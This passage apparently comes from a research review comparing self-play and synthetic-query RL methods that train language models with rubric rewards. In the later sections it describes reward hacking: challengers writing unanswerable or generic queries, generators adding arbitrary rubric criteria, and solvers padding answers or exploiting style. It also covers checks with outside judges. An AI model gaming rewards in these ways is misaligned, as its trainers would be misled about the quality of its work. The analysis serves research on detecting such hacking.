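*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, August 2026) rewards the challenger for low solver scores and also trains the judge. The judge is an existing preference-based reward model, so the results are not evidence about rubrics. It learns from pairs of answers in which the researchers assume in advance which answer is better. In one kind of pair, the solver's answer should be better than the challenger's, because only the solver has been trained to answer queries. In the other, an answer assembled from solutions to several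 subtasks should be better than one the solver wrote in a single attempt.

Li, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, use no self-play. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro turned documents into about 102,000 queries with reference answers and rubrics, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked them. The policy then trained on this fixed set with GRPO. The table gives the main result for each of the four methods, in percent or points out of 100:

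| Method and policy | Test | Before training | Comparison | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POP, Qwen2.5-7B | 500 HealthBench queries | 26.7 | 27.5 (more pre-training on the same documents) | 29.6 |
| ARISE-RL, Qwen3.5-9B | Four agent benchmarks | 47.7 | 53.1 (Dr. Zero, an earlier self-play method) | 56.9 |
| J-Zero, Qwen3-4B-Base | Three open-ended benchmarks | 9.6 | 16.4 (judge never updated) | 20.8 |
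| ARES, Qwen3-4B-Base | Seven mixed benchmarks | not reported | 49.7 (SFT on the same data) | 52.7 |

These gains are not comparable, and much of each may come from something other than the queries. ARISE-RL also has GPT-5.2 write notes on what went wrong in earlier attempts. If the notes help, training pushes the policy to behave as it does when it can read them. Removing this step lowers the average from 56.9 to 50.2 and drops both research benchmarks below the starting model. Removing the difficulty reward lowers the average only to about 53.5, so the biggest contribution came from a step that relies on a stronger model's advice.

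J-Zero's improvement depended heavily on the starting model. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as challenger and solver, the average on the same three open-ended benchmarks rose only from 17.0 to 17.3.

For ARES, Li and colleagues compared four rewards on the same queries. Query-specific rubrics gave the best average, 52.7, compared with 51.8 for one general rubric. That lead comes entirely from IFEval. On the other six benchmarks, the general rubric averaged 52.8 and the query-specific rubrics 52.3. On HealthBench, the query-specific rubrics scored lowest of the four rewards. ARES also beat RL with pass-or-fail rewards, which averaged 48.3. The researchers did not test rubric rewards on a different set of queries, so the benefit of the synthetic queries themselves is unknown.

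In a small test of query quality, Huang and colleagues had the stronger GPT-4o-mini write POP's queries and left the rest of the method unchanged. The HealthBench score was about the same. They suggest that the training set was too small for better queries to help, or that the stronger model's queries were too hard.

### Bad queries that earn a high reward

A model that earns its reward from another model's failures doesn't have to write a good query. Suppose the challenger writes, "What was my son's temperature last night?" The solver can't know, so an honest answer and an invented one may both score close to 0. J-Zero would give the challenger nearly the full reward, because for a well-formed query its formula is

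$$R_C = \max(0,\; 1 - \bar r - \text{repetition penalty})$$

where $\bar r$ is the solver's average score. SCOPE and ARISE-RL give no difficulty reward when every attempt fails. Each method also has other safeguards:

| Method | Unanswerable or malformed queries | Repetition | Bad grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOPE | Judge's two checks and a format reward; discards average scores outside 0.2–0.8 | One query per article | Frozen judge writes the rubric from the documents |
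| ARISE-RL | Zero reward if the query or rubric is missing | Removes duplicates; shows the generator its last ten queries | Generator must call a tool first |
| J-Zero | Negative reward for bad format; trains only on queries with the most varied scores | Penalty for similar wording | Updates the judge |
| POP | Drops bad formats and queries whose answers all score the same | One query per document | Rubric writer sees the document and a reference answer |
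| ARES | Claude checks that the query makes sense without the document | Removes duplicates; varies the intended reader | Claude checks the rubric |

J-Zero's filter would probably keep the question about last night's temperature away from the solver, since all the answers should score about the same. But the challenger would already have earned its reward and learned to write more questions like it. Chu and colleagues don't report how many queries were unanswerable. The example queries they print are ordinary requests, like a family trip to Paris or a marketing plan for a coffee shop. Their repetition penalty compares wording, so the challenger could avoid it by paraphrasing a request.

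A target of 50% can't rule out bad queries either. When Kwan and colleagues removed the judge's two checks from SCOPE, the challenger hacked its reward by drifting toward generic queries that had nothing to do with the article but on which the solver still got middling scores. As a result, Qwen3-8B's average had fallen to 37.4 by the third iteration, just below where it started, compared with 43.1 for the full method.

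The generator in ARISE-RL could do this more directly because it also writes the rubric. Suppose its query asks for a hotel near the station, and its rubric requires the answer to list exactly three hotels. If half the solver's attempts happen to list three, the generator gets the maximum reward and the solver learns an arbitrary habit. The generator's instructions forbid requirements that the user didn't ask for, but its reward doesn't penalize them.

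Zhang and colleagues show that the frozen starting model passes fewer of the generated queries after each cycle, and conclude that the queries are getting harder. Arbitrary criteria would also lower the pass rate. People could check for this by reading a sample of queries from each cycle and marking the criteria that a good answer might reasonably fail.

The difficulty reward gives the generator some incentive to avoid criteria that are easy to game, since the reward drops to zero once the solver can satisfy a rubric every time with a trick. But a trick that works in half the attempts earns the generator as much as a fair test would, so the reward may not discourage the trick until the solver has already learned it.

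Bad queries can appear even when nothing rewards them. One query in POP's training data was generated from a document about bacterial enzymes. It describes a patient with an RNA abnormality and asks, "Given the context of the paper", which enzymes might help. The solver never sees the paper, yet the rubric gives a weight of 4 to naming four proteins from it. POP's filters did not catch this. ARES checks for this fault by testing whether a query makes sense on its own, but the check depends on a much stronger model than the policy.

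### Checks with outside judges

None of these five papers measures hacking as Mahmoud and colleagues did, by having other judges regrade the policy's answers throughout training. Huang and colleagues come closest in their definition, which is that reward hacking occurs when the answer POP ranks higher is actually the worse one. GPT-4o-mini, using rubrics it wrote itself, ranked 85.1% of the pairs in the same order as POP, or 82.0% when POP's rubric writer had no access to the document. In a separate test on HealthBench queries, where GPT-4o-mini graded with rubrics written by physicians, agreement was 79.1%.

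So roughly 15% to 20% of the pairs may have been labeled with the wrong preference. POP also scored its own answers more leniently than GPT-4o-mini did. Using the same rubrics, it gave higher scores on 56% of answers and lower scores on 23%. These checks measure errors in the training data, but not whether the policy learned to exploit them.

Chu and colleagues also checked the training pairs that update J-Zero's judge. Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with 87.9% of the solver-over-challenger pairs in the first iteration, but with only 21.1% of the subtask pairs. Because the researchers used equal numbers of each, only about 55% of the judge's first training labels were right by this measure. Agreement on the subtask pairs passed 50% in the fourth iteration and later reached 70% to 80%. This fits the finding that updating the judge made little difference during the first three iterations.

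The updated judge also became harder to fool with style. Its accuracy rose from 85.1% to 89.9% on difficult pairs from RM-Bench, a test of reward models, in which the better answer is written more plainly than the worse one. This should make reward hacking through style less effective, but Chu and colleagues did not check how often the solver's answers relied on style to score well.

ARISE-RL is the hardest to assess because GPT-5.2 graded both training and test answers. Three people used the same rubrics to regrade 50 of the final model's answers on each of two benchmarks. Their majority judgment agreed with GPT-5.2's 82.3% of the time on the research benchmark and 77.9% on the travel benchmark. Zhang and colleagues don't report whether GPT-5.2's mistakes favored the model, or whether GPT-5.2 made fewer mistakes when grading answers the model wrote before training.

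SCOPE's results are more convincing because GPT-5.4-mini, which had no part in training, graded the open-ended tests. Without the length penalty, the solver clearly hacked the reward. It wrote longer and longer answers, then cut back its reasoning to make room for them, and Qwen3-8B's average fell to 32.8, well below where it began. With the penalty, the solver also improved on short-answer questions, which have known answers and leave little room for padding, so the gains are unlikely to be mostly hacking. It is still unclear whether SCOPE's long answers are better overall, because several of the open-ended benchmarks use rubrics that could reward the same habits as the training rubrics.
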